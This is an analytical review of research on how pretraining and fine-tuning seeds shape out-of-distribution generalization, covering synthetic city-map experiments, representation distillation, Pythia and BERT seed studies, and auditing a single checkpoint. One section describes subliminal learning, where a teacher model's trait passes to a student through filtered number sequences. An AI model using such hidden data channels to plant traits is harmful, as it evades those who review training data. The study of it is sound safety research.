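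The super checkpoint's median of 0.392 is just below the limit for its tier, so Yang and Park's statement that super, good and bad checkpoints keep their tier is not quite right for it. The third boundary checkpoint has a median of 0.129, so at least half of its runs would have put it in the bad tier. Each of the 278 checkpoints got its tier from a single fine-tuning run, so some of the 216 bad ones would probably pass the cut-off with a different fine-tuning seed.

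Fine-tuning again with new seeds might therefore help a developer who has a boundary checkpoint, if they have OOD data to tell which run is better. It would probably not help with checkpoints like the two bad ones in the grid, since none of their 28 runs came close to the cut-off.

The bad checkpoints are so consistent partly because their median scores, 0.060 and 0.084, are at the floor of the scale, about what a model would get by guessing. Models fine-tuned from the same bad checkpoint may still behave differently, because two models that guess could both score 0.06 while giving different answers to nearly every question. Per-example agreement, which Sellam and colleagues measured for BERT, would show whether they behave alike.

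### Comparison with BERT

The 74% is about twice the 35% implied by the MultiBERTs' individual answers on HANS, but it is for accuracy, where independent variation between answers averages out. The rough MultiBERTs estimate for accuracy on HANS was 30% or more, which is compatible with 74%.

The fine-tuning seed also controls less in the synthetic experiment, because these models need no new output layer for it to initialize. Adding one would probably increase the variance from fine-tuning and lower the share from pretraining.

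BERT-Base is also about 70 times larger than these models. Apart from some tests on Pythia, all the evidence comes from one artificial world, with one fine-tuning task and one learning rate. A higher learning rate might move the weights further from the checkpoint and give the fine-tuning seed more influence. Yang and Park say they don't know whether their findings hold for pretraining at scale. Their study is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

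The experiment therefore estimates the pretraining seed's share fairly precisely, but in a setting that favors a large share. The BERT grids are closer to ordinary practice, but their estimates are much less precise.

### Measurements that miss the good checkpoints

Pretraining loss gives developers some indication, before fine-tuning, of which checkpoints will generalize well. Checkpoints with lower loss tend to have higher OOD accuracy, with a correlation of −0.41, so loss accounts for about 17% of the variance in OOD accuracy.

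But loss is a poor way to find the best checkpoints. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, two were in the top two tiers, compared with an average of 1.5 for a random 27. With so few checkpoints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, so a low loss might still raise the odds severalfold. Even at 24%, about three out of four checkpoints chosen this way would be outside the top two tiers.

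Yang and Park also compared runs at nearly the same loss. For 266 of the runs, they took the first checkpoint with a held-out loss within 0.005 of 0.960 and fine-tuned it for half the usual time. Some runs reached this loss after 230,000 steps, while others needed all 656,000. OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, and 53 of the 266 passed the cut-off. Runs that reached the loss sooner did slightly better.

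A run's score at this matched loss has a correlation of 0.84 with the score from its final checkpoint. The pretraining share equals the correlation between two fine-tunings of the same final checkpoint, which is about 0.74 in the random grid. These figures come from different sets of runs, but they suggest that an earlier version of a checkpoint predicts the outcome about as well as a second fine-tuning of the finished one. The differences between runs must therefore be largely in place by the time they reach this loss. Park saw something similar inside a model trained only on angles, where the internal arrangement of the cities stopped changing after about the first 15% of training.

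Scores on the pretraining tasks don't separate the tiers either. Yang and Park tested all 278 models on the distance task at 42 points during pretraining, and the tiers' scores overlapped at every point. The other six tasks gave the same result. Simple measures of how the finished models represent the cities, such as how many dimensions the representations occupy or how far apart the two groups lie, had correlations with OOD accuracy between −0.16 and 0.16. A linear probe did better but still missed most of the good checkpoints.

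In-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning is more informative, with a correlation of 0.51, but many models score near the maximum. The median is 0.89, and many models that fail across groups score as high within groups as those that succeed. The speed of learning may be a better sign. In-distribution accuracy after 4% of fine-tuning, before most models get close to the maximum, ranks the checkpoints in roughly the right order.

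### Initial weights and data order

The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, and either could make a checkpoint good. To separate their effects, Yang and Park took ten seeds from across the tiers and combined each seed's initial weights with every seed's data order, much as Dodge and colleagues had done for fine-tuning. This required 90 pretraining runs in addition to the original ten. They fine-tuned each of the 100 checkpoints once.

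A seed's high score did not carry over when its initial weights or data order were paired with those of other seeds. A seed's original score has a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other nine data orders, and of 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other nine sets of weights. The best seed originally scored 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with the other orders, and its order averaged 0.18 with the other weights.

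Recombining the ten seeds worked no better than drawing new seeds at random, even though three of the ten were in the top two tiers. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 (16%) passed the cut-off and two (2%) reached the good tier. Of the 278 original runs, 22% passed and 5% reached the good tier or better. The best two combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than both of the seeds it came from. The seeds for the 0.35 combination had scored 0.13 and 0.30.

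Yang and Park conclude that the outcome depends on an interaction between initial weights and data order. This is plausible, but with only ten seeds, a measured correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true one from about −0.70 to 0.55. Some of the apparent interaction may also be noise between identical runs, since they ran each combination only once and mention fixing every source of randomness only for a separate experiment. Such noise would not change the pretraining share, which includes all differences between checkpoints, whatever their cause. But it could make it impossible to recreate a good checkpoint from its seed.

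At first sight, a larger experiment seems to contradict the finding that neither component matters much alone. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, pretrained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (pieces of words) of web text. They varied the initial weights, the data order or both, with five models in each condition, and measured the standard deviation of the final loss. The last column, which is not in their paper, compares the variances:

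| What varies | Standard deviation of loss | Variance relative to varying both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0082 | 100% |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 | 86% |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 77% |

Changing only the initial weights produces 86% of the variance, and changing only the data order produces 77%. These add up to 163%, as one would expect if much of the variance came from the interaction between the two. Each figure includes the interaction as well as that factor's general effect, so the sum counts the interaction twice. By this arithmetic, the interaction accounts for 63% of the variance, initial weights for 23% and data order for 14%.

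The two experiments are therefore compatible. Changing either component creates a new combination and so a new outcome, but a component that did well in one combination may do badly in the next. Noise between identical runs can't explain Kim and colleagues' result, because their training has no other source of randomness. But their estimates are very rough, because with five models per condition, the ratio of two variances could be wrong by a factor of almost ten. Kim and colleagues also measured loss on familiar text, which Yang and Park's results show can reveal little about OOD accuracy.

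Studies disagree on whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. Jordan cites one study of image classifiers in which fixing the initial weights made the predictions of repeated runs more alike but fixing the data order did not, and another in which data order had the larger effect. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the seed as a whole also affects OOD accuracy. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, combining five sets of initial weights with three data orders in each of 18 settings. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but on unfamiliar ones some were almost always wrong and others mostly right. Which rule a model learned depended mainly on its number of layers and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small, but the seed also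 affected it. These models had no separate fine-tuning stage, so the experiment can't show whether such differences survive fine-tuning.

If the interaction is real, developers can't save the initial weights of a good run and expect them to produce another good run when the training data change. They would have to keep the finished checkpoint, or find a way to copy what it has learned into another model.

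## Transplanting and swapping what pretraining left behind

A variance share measures how much the pretraining seed matters, but it doesn't identify what differs between the checkpoints. To find out, researchers have to change something inside a checkpoint, or swap the data they fine-tune it on, and see whether the fine-tuned model behaves differently. Yang and Park suspected that their synthetic models differ in how they represent the cities internally. They tested this by giving models a correct map, copying one checkpoint's representation into another, and limiting how much fine-tuning could change the representation.

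### Supplying the true coordinates

These transformers keep a list of 128 numbers for every character of the input, and each layer adds to the values in that list. In the first experiment, a learned linear function turned each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, the program added these to the model's own values at the last digit of the city's name, before every layer except the first.

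In a control condition, the program shuffled the coordinates, so that each city always received the same pair but the pair belonged to another city. Each figure below is an average over six pretraining seeds with four fine-tuning seeds each:

| Condition | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinates | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True coordinates | 0.97 | 0.90 |

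The shuffled coordinates rule out the explanation that the models improved only because the extra numbers marked each city as a single thing instead of a string of digits. When Yang and Park removed the true coordinates at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below, so the models were relying on the coordinates.

These models came from a separate implementation with different pretraining tasks and settings, so the three conditions are comparable with each other but not with the 278 runs. The models also read the coordinates from the added numbers instead of building their own map. The experiment therefore shows that a correct map is enough for a model to generalize, but not that the good checkpoints among the 278 have one.

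### Copying a representation between checkpoints

The second experiment comes closer to that question, because it uses only what ordinary pretraining produced. Yang and Park took a checkpoint from the super tier as the teacher and two from the bad tier as recipients. They added the following term to each recipient's training loss:

*L*(θ) = ‖*h*₅(*x*; θ) − *h*₅(*x*; θ_teacher)‖²

Here *x* is a piece of text, θ is the recipient's weights, and *h*₅ is the list of numbers after the fifth of the six layers. Reducing this term pulls the recipient's representation of the text toward the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. The recipient first continues pretraining on ordinary pretraining text with the extra term, then goes through fine-tuning with the term still active.

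For comparison, they distilled the teacher's behavior, which means training the recipient to give the same probabilities for the next character as the teacher does on the same pretraining text. OOD accuracy after fine-tuning was as follows:

| Treatment | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Behavior distillation | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Behavior distillation, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
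| Representation distillation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Behavior distillation did make the outputs more alike, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) from 0.060 to 0.026 for one recipient and from 0.095 to 0.021 for the other. A checkpoint can therefore predict the pretraining text almost exactly as a good checkpoint does and still generalize badly after fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that pretraining loss is a poor way to pick the best checkpoints.

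Using the recipient's own original representation as the target also left OOD accuracy at or below the 0.205 cut-off, so the extra term doesn't help much by itself. The choice of teacher matters too. When Yang and Park used a shorter procedure to distill each of 274 checkpoints into the same recipient, every checkpoint raised the recipient's score above its original 0.07, and the best raised it to 0.32.

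There are two reasons to be careful about calling this a transplant. First, the recipients passed the cut-off only when they were still being trained toward the teacher during fine-tuning. In single runs, recipients that went through the first stage and then plain fine-tuning scored only 0.10 and 0.20, and the 0.20 later fell to 0.13. Holding the representation close to where the first stage had left it gave 0.12 to 0.17. Second, the effect is partial. The teacher had scored at least 0.40, so the recipients closed at most about 60% of the gap.

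The experiment also may not explain the variance behind the 74% pretraining share, which is for scores after plain fine-tuning. In a test with 29 teachers and three recipients, a teacher's score after plain fine-tuning did not predict how much it helped (the correlation was −0.21, compatible with zero for a sample that small). The teacher's score when fine-tuning could change its representation only slowly did predict it. In the larger test with 274 teachers, the correlation with that score was 0.70.

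Distillation can even supply something that was missing from the recipient's pretraining data. One recipient, like the baseline models, had never seen a statement relating the two groups of cities. It scored 0.080 after plain fine-tuning, 0.078 after behavior distillation and 0.320 after representation distillation. Yang and Park also tried giving such models the missing statements after pretraining, but none of 25 runs passed the cut-off. The teacher and recipient differ in their data as well as their seeds, so this result is better evidence of how hard it is to repair a representation late than of how much seeds matter.

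### Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the representation

Most bad checkpoints still learn the fine-tuning task within each group, which is puzzling if they represent the cities poorly. Yang and Park think they do so by reworking the representation. In support of this, the checkpoints whose weights changed most during plain fine-tuning tended to generalize worst (a correlation of −0.40). The amount of change differed between tiers in the layers up to the fifth, but was about the same in the last layer.

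To test the idea, they used the same loss term but made each model's own layer-5 representation the target. They regularly reset the target to the model's current representation, so the representation could drift only slowly. They call this representation regularization.

With regularization, in-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Its correlation with OOD accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67 because many bad checkpoints could no longer fit even the in-distribution examples. In a pair where only one checkpoint generalizes, that checkpoint has the higher in-distribution accuracy about 95% of the time.

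Regularization also helps some checkpoints keep their out-of-distribution performance. The two good-tier checkpoints that had fallen to 0.25–0.27 by the end of plain fine-tuning finished at 0.31–0.35 with regularization. A bad checkpoint stayed between 0.06 and 0.09 with or without it. When the target stayed fixed at the original representation, the two good checkpoints finished at only 0.17–0.28, so the method needs some tuning.

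Some of the variation in OOD accuracy after plain fine-tuning therefore seems to come from how much of a good representation fine-tuning destroys. This may not hold for other tasks. The cities stay in the same places in this task, so a model with a good map doesn't need to change it. If a task required a new representation, regularization would prevent both good and bad checkpoints from learning it.

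None of this identifies which property of the representation matters, because the loss term copies or protects everything in layer 5. The best clue is the linear probe, which did better than the simple measures. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model questions from the new task and fitted a linear regression to predict the correct angle from the model's activations at the equals sign, just before its answer. The probe's performance had a correlation of 0.32 with OOD accuracy after plain fine-tuning and 0.64 after regularized fine-tuning. So models tended to do better out of distribution when the answer was already easy to read from the checkpoint, but we still don't know what about the arrangement of the cities makes it easy to read.

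### Distillation between Pythia seeds

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment with language models pretrained on ordinary text, using the ten public Pythia seeds at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text describes 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries. It gives the city where each person lives and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also includes a question and answer about which country they live in. The OOD test uses the same question for the other 160, so the model has to combine two facts it learned separately. Guessing would score 0.05.

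After plain fine-tuning, the ten seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at the smaller size and between 0.30 and 0.54 at the larger. Each seed had only one fine-tuning run, so these ranges reflect *P* + *T*, and the two can't be separated.

Noise alone may explain the range at the smaller size, rather than any difference between the models. If the test has one question per person, independent errors on 160 questions would give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The best and worst of ten normally distributed scores are typically about three standard deviations apart, so noise could produce a range of about 11 points, which is what Yang and Park observed. At the larger size, noise could produce only about half of the observed range.

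The evidence for distillation is stronger because each condition has several fine-tuning runs. At 160 million parameters, the weakest seed averaged 0.222 after plain fine-tuning. Distilling a strong seed's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.403, higher than any of the ten seeds scored after plain fine-tuning. As a control, distilling the weak seed's own representation gave 0.256. Distilling at layer 2 was no better than a self-distillation control, but it also used half the weight on the distillation loss, so depth may not be the only reason.

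At 410 million parameters, they tried the same three weights at each of three layers, with two teachers and two recipients. The table gives the range of average OOD accuracy over these settings:

| Recipient | Layer (of 24) | Distilled from a teacher | Own representation as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.278 after plain fine-tuning) | 16 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.36–0.37 |
| | 20 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.34–0.39 |
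| | 22 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Second (0.370 after plain fine-tuning) | 16 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.42–0.47 |
| | 20 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.31–0.37 |
| | 22 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.31–0.36 |

Only the two deeper layers gave a clear advantage over the control. For the second recipient, the control at those layers did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, so the gain over plain fine-tuning (0.11 to 0.18) is the fairer measure. Behavior distillation again failed. It led the recipients to choose the same next token as the teacher 92% to 96% of the time, but their OOD accuracy stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning.

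Yang and Park picked these layers and weights after an earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12, with larger weights, did no better than the control. They chose the two teachers by their scores with regularization, 0.48 and 0.47. One teacher scored only 0.30 after plain fine-tuning, about the same as the weakest seed, yet both teachers raised that seed's score to at least 0.47 at the deeper layers.

One explanation is that some checkpoints can support better OOD performance than plain fine-tuning produces, as seems to happen in the synthetic world. If so, a poor OOD score after plain fine-tuning doesn't show that the checkpoint lacks what the task needs. Another explanation is that almost any second checkpoint would help as a teacher. Distilling from a weak Pythia seed would test this, but at this size Yang and Park used only the two highest-scoring seeds. Even 410 million parameters is small by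 current standards, so the results are little evidence of whether the effect persists in the models that companies deploy.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Copying a representation in this way is simplest when both models have the same architecture. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) instead swapped the fine-tuning data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which can be done with any pair of models. Developers had previously fine-tuned OLMo to follow instructions with a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5 with one called Flan. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both datasets, using three seeds for each combination, for a total of twelve models.

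They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In a test for anchoring, for example, the model chooses what percentage of a budget to allocate. In one version, the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the irrelevant number shifts the model's answer in the same direction it usually shifts people's answers.

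Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, gives the clearest result. On one measure, OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10 respectively. Both models had scored close to zero before fine-tuning, but the direction of the bias that appeared afterward depended on the base model.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, because the models group better by base model than by instruction data. Both groupings are weak, though, scoring 0.10 and 0.03 respectively on a standard measure where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfectly separate groups.

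The fine-tuning seed also seems to matter more than either the base model or the dataset. If one treats each model's 32 scores as a point in space, two models with different bases are 1.33 apart on average, and two with the same base are 1.18 apart. The standard deviations that Itzhak and colleagues report imply that two models that differ only in fine-tuning seed would typically be about 1.09 apart. Squaring these distances puts the base model's share of the variance at roughly 20% and the fine-tuning seed's at about two thirds. Both figures are very rough because they come from only two base models and three seeds. Still, the results support the narrower claim that the choice between these two base models matters more than the choice between these two datasets.

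The base models also differ in much more than their pretraining seeds, including architecture and training data, so even the 20% can't be attributed to the seed. The same swap between two Pythia models of the same size, trained from different seeds, would isolate the seed's effect, and both the models and the method are public.

The result seems less likely to depend on the fine-tuning method. To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. But they found the same grouping by base model in six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other teams had fine-tuned without LoRA.

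### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

The same fine-tuning data can affect one base model and not another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

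Animal preferences generally failed to pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models, even though the tests used only animals for which each model could pass the preference to a copy of itself. The one exception was the pair of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount ε*d*. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs on some input change by about ε*Jd*. A student that takes one small step to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, moves its own weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's is

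*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖²,

which can't be negative. This holds for any input, so even number sequences can pull the student toward the teacher's other habits. If the two start from different weights, their outputs already differ before the teacher learns anything, and the student's step mostly reflects that older difference. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, although it covers only a single small step and real fine-tuning takes many.

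The language models in these tests, like OLMo and T5, differ in more than their seeds. But Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment with small image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. They gave each network 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's initial weights learned to recognize digits without ever seeing one, and a student with different initial weights did not. Some of the effect returned when the second student first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs, so similar behavior at the start can partly replace identical weights.

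Yang and Park see their failed behavior distillation as an instance of the same rule, since their teachers and recipients came from different seeds. The parallel is loose, because subliminal learning passes on a trait the teacher already shows, whereas their distillation had to pass on an ability that appears only after further fine-tuning.

Sharing a base model also does not guarantee the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models such as Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depends on how many weights LoRA adds and disappears when fine-tuning can change all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions placed before the user's question). Without that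 prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. The digit classifiers did not use LoRA, so this objection does not apply to them. They remain the clearest case here in which a difference in initial weights alone determines what a network learns from the same data.

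## What an audit of one pretrained model can establish

The experiments that separate the effects of the two seeds all compare several pretrained checkpoints. An auditor examining a model before its release may have only one checkpoint and no means of pretraining another. The auditor can still answer some questions by fine-tuning that checkpoint many times, which takes much less compute than pretraining.

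### Three claims an auditor might make

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a checkpoint, tests the resulting model on out-of-distribution data and finds no problems. Like any claim about a fine-tuned model, the auditor's conclusion can apply to that model alone (a *model claim*), to every model the same recipe would produce from that checkpoint (a *checkpoint claim*) or to the whole training procedure (a *procedure claim*).

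| Claim | Seeds that could have been different | Variance that matters | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Neither | Only noise from the choice of test items | Nothing |
| Checkpoint | Fine-tuning | *T*, for this checkpoint | Fine-tuning |
| Procedure | Both | *P* + *T* | Pretraining and fine-tuning |

When a claim is about one particular fine-tuned model, the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds are already fixed, so variance between seeds doesn't add uncertainty to the claim. The remaining uncertainty comes from the finite test set, and the auditor can reduce it by adding test items.

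A checkpoint claim depends on how much the fine-tuning seed affects this checkpoint, which may be far more or less than average. It also covers only one fine-tuning recipe. If a customer fine-tunes the same checkpoint on other data, the result may fall well outside the range the auditor saw, because *T* measures only the effect of new seeds.

If one checkpoint has a fault, we know that its recipe can produce that fault, but not whether it does so in most pretraining runs or in one out of a hundred. One sound checkpoint is very weak evidence that others from the same recipe would be sound too.

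### Ten fine-tuning runs may count as little more than one

The average score of *m* models fine-tuned from one checkpoint has a variance of *P* + *T*/*m* around the average over many pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, where *P* is the variance due to the pretraining seed and *T* is the variance due to the fine-tuning seed. More fine-tuning runs shrink *T*/*m* but not *P*, because every run starts from the same checkpoint.

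We can convert this into a number of independent runs, meaning runs that each start from a new checkpoint. The average of *m*′ independent runs has a variance of (*P* + *T*)/*m*′. Setting this equal to *P* + *T*/*m*, and writing ρ for the pretraining share, gives

*m*′ = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.736, the share that Yang and Park found in their random grid, ten fine-tuning runs count as 10/7.62, or about 1.3 independent runs. However many runs the auditor adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.36. The result depends heavily on the share:

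| Pretraining share | 10 runs count as | 100 runs count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 35% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 73.6% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, because the 73.6% comes from a synthetic world and nobody knows the share for a large commercial model. For the BERT recipe, the rough estimate of the share for HANS accuracy was 30% or more. At 30%, the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from one checkpoint count as about three independent models.

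Other fields that sample in groups use the same correction. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) calls the denominator, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the "design effect" for studies that sample several animals from each group, such as a herd. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that ρ typically lies between 0.01 and 0.10 in medical education when researchers assign whole sites or programs to a treatment. At ρ = 0.05, twenty learners in one group count as about ten independent learners, while twenty fine-tunings at ρ = 0.736 count as only 1.3 independent fine-tunings. Even at the low values of ρ found in education, the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

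An auditor who ignores variation between checkpoints will understate the uncertainty in an estimate of the procedure's average. In Yang and Park's random grid, the standard deviation was 0.036 between checkpoints and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs. With ten runs from one checkpoint, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.021/√10, or 0.007. The correct standard error is about 0.037, more than five times as large, because it includes the variation between checkpoints. If both effects were normally distributed, the auditor's 95% interval would contain the procedure's average only about a third of the time. More runs from the same checkpoint would narrow the interval without making the estimate much more accurate, so the interval would miss the average more often.

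The auditor also can't fix this by calculating ρ, because the ten scores give an estimate of *T* but no information about *P*. Any correction has to use a value of ρ from a study of other models.

### Traits that few pretraining runs produce

An auditor may care less about the average than about whether a rare fault exists. Stevenson says that one of the standard reasons for calculating a sample size is to be confident of detecting an event if it is present at a given rate.

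If a trait appears in a fraction *r* of pretraining runs, the chance that *k* checkpoints include at least one with the trait is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. In the synthetic study, 15 of the 278 checkpoints, or 5.4%, reached the top two tiers. That trait is good generalization, but the arithmetic would be the same for a fault:

| Checkpoints | Chance of at least one with the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 24% |
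| 10 | 43% |
| 25 | 75% |
| 54 | 95% |

So it takes about 54 checkpoints to have a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once. Like the share, this number illustrates the scale of the problem and doesn't predict how common any fault is in real models. It's approximate even for the synthetic procedure, because with 15 cases in 278, the true rate could be about 3% to 9%, and the number of checkpoints needed could be roughly 30 to 100.

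The calculation also assumes that one fine-tuning run is enough to reveal the trait. If only half of the models fine-tuned from an affected checkpoint show it, the auditor would need about 110 checkpoints with one run each, or 62 with three runs each. Repeated fine-tuning is therefore a useful addition to a sample of checkpoints, especially since it takes less compute than pretraining. But an auditor with only one checkpoint can't use it to find a fault that checkpoint doesn't have.

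If an auditor tests *k* checkpoints for a fault and finds it in none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of pretraining runs with that fault is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). This limit is 11% for 25 checkpoints and 95% for one.

### The objection that only the deployed checkpoint matters

A developer might object that variance across hypothetical pretraining runs may interest researchers but is irrelevant to deciding whether to release a particular model. Users will interact only with models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and the checkpoints that other seeds would have produced can't harm anyone because they don't exist.

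The objection is right for model claims and checkpoint claims. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model relies on a shortcut should test that model, and can ignore *P*. The objection fails when someone applies a result to another checkpoint. Developers do this when they assume that an earlier finding or fix still holds for a retrained model or a successor. It also happens with model organisms, which are models researchers deliberately train to show a fault so they can study it or test ways of detecting it. A detection method that works on a model organism built from one checkpoint may work less well on a checkpoint that represents the same behavior differently.

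Sellam and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which comparing single checkpoints misleads a researcher about a treatment for gender bias. The researcher measures a gender-bias correlation of 0.35 in a BERT checkpoint, and the treatment lowers it to 0.25. The researcher then pretrains a new checkpoint with the treatment applied from the beginning and measures 0.30. This difference of 0.05 is almost no evidence that early treatment works less well, because two untreated checkpoints from separate pretraining runs typically differ by about 0.16 on this measure. In the real experiment, the average correlation over 25 checkpoints was 0.064 lower with treatment from the beginning than with treatment of existing checkpoints. If treated checkpoints vary about as much as untreated ones, comparing a single pair would have given the opposite result about a third of the time.

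A treatment can also help one checkpoint and do nothing for another. Yang and Park fine-tuned four synthetic checkpoints while keeping each one's internal representation close to its pretrained state. OOD accuracy rose to between 0.30 and 0.40 for a super checkpoint and a boundary checkpoint, but stayed near chance for two bad ones. The super checkpoint also forgot less of what it had learned in pretraining. Its error on the distance task at the end of fine-tuning was 183 map units instead of 435, while the error of the other three didn't improve. An auditor who had only the super checkpoint would have reported that the method improves generalization and cuts forgetting by more than half.

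Some treatments carry over to other checkpoints. When Yang and Park copied the representation of one good checkpoint into eight others, seven improved from 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35, and the eighth reached 0.20. Two of the eight had also seen different pretraining data, so the method seems fairly robust within this synthetic world.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides an example with larger models, of 3 billion weights. It tests whether a language model benefits from an extra stage of training on an artificial language before pretraining. For the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions, it repeated the experiment with three pretraining seeds. Without the extra stage, average scores on downstream tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. This gain is about seven times the standard deviation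 between seeds, so any one of the three seeds would have led to the same conclusion about downstream scores. But on a separate test of word-for-word text retrieval, the extra stage helped with two seeds and slightly hurt with the third.

So for a finding about a treatment, the important quantity is how much the treatment's effect varies between checkpoints. This variation can be small even when the checkpoints themselves differ a lot, and it can't be estimated from one checkpoint. *P* also includes only the variation from a new seed, which is the mildest change a developer could make. Successor models usually differ in data, size or architecture too.

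### Faults that models share

The pretraining seed can matter even if nobody retrains the model, because all the models fine-tuned from a checkpoint share it. Suppose a company fine-tunes ten products from one checkpoint, and a fault affects 5.4% of checkpoints and every model fine-tuned from them. There is a 5.4% chance that all ten products have the fault and a 94.6% chance that none do. If each product came from its own checkpoint, there would be a 43% chance that at least one had the fault and practically no chance that all ten did. The expected number of faulty products is 0.54 in both cases, but sharing a checkpoint makes it much more likely that all ten are faulty.

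Sharing a pretrained checkpoint also makes it harder for one model to check another. The HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut fails have two possible labels, so when two models disagree, exactly one is wrong, and a person could review the item. In Sellam and colleagues' figures, models fine-tuned from different checkpoints disagree on 18.1% of these items, and models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint disagree on 11.7%. A checker fine-tuned from the same checkpoint would expose about a third fewer errors than one from a separate pretraining run.

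Kim and colleagues combined models from several pretraining runs into an ensemble to take advantage of their differences. They found that varying only the initial weights or only the data order gives most of the benefit, and that varying the data order helps more. But they measured loss, and the models in an ensemble with lower loss could still share a fault that ordinary text rarely exposes.

### What an auditor can do with one checkpoint

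The simplest option is to fine-tune the checkpoint with several seeds and run the OOD test each time. This directly tests a claim about the checkpoint and shows whether the checkpoint is borderline. The boundary checkpoints in the synthetic study were borderline in this sense, with scores on both sides of the cut-off. A handful of runs can miss that a checkpoint is borderline. If each run has a 20% chance of showing a fault, five runs have a 33% chance of showing none, and getting that chance below 5% takes 14 runs.

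Consistent results also don't mean that the checkpoint is good, since the bad checkpoints in the synthetic study were among the most consistent. With only one checkpoint, an auditor can't easily tell whether an observed range is unusually wide. Yang and Park could calculate that the median checkpoint in the random grid had a range of 0.06 over ten runs only because they had 43 checkpoints.

A second option is to probe the checkpoint before fine-tuning, with a linear regression like Yang and Park's. Their probe takes little compute because it needs only 2,500 questions from the new task and no further training of the model.

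The 27 checkpoints with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 in the top two tiers, a real improvement over the 1.5 that a random 27 would include on average. But the other 20 were not in those tiers. Yang and Park couldn't show that the probe works better than picking the checkpoints with the lowest pretraining loss, which found two of the 15. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

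A probe score from a single checkpoint tells an auditor little without scores from other checkpoints of the same kind. If such scores existed, finding the checkpoint in the top tenth would raise the chance that it is one of the good ones from 5.4% to about 26%, with an interval from 11% to 46%. Finding it outside the top tenth would lower the chance to about 3%. The auditor would also need questions with known answers that bring out the behavior. Such questions are easy to write for angles between cities but much harder for a fault nobody has described yet.

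The auditor can also fine-tune with representation regularization, which lets the representation change only slowly. In the synthetic study, whether a checkpoint reached 0.70 in-distribution accuracy under this restriction predicted fairly well whether it generalized. Unlike the probe, this test gives a pass or fail for a single checkpoint, and it needs no OOD data.

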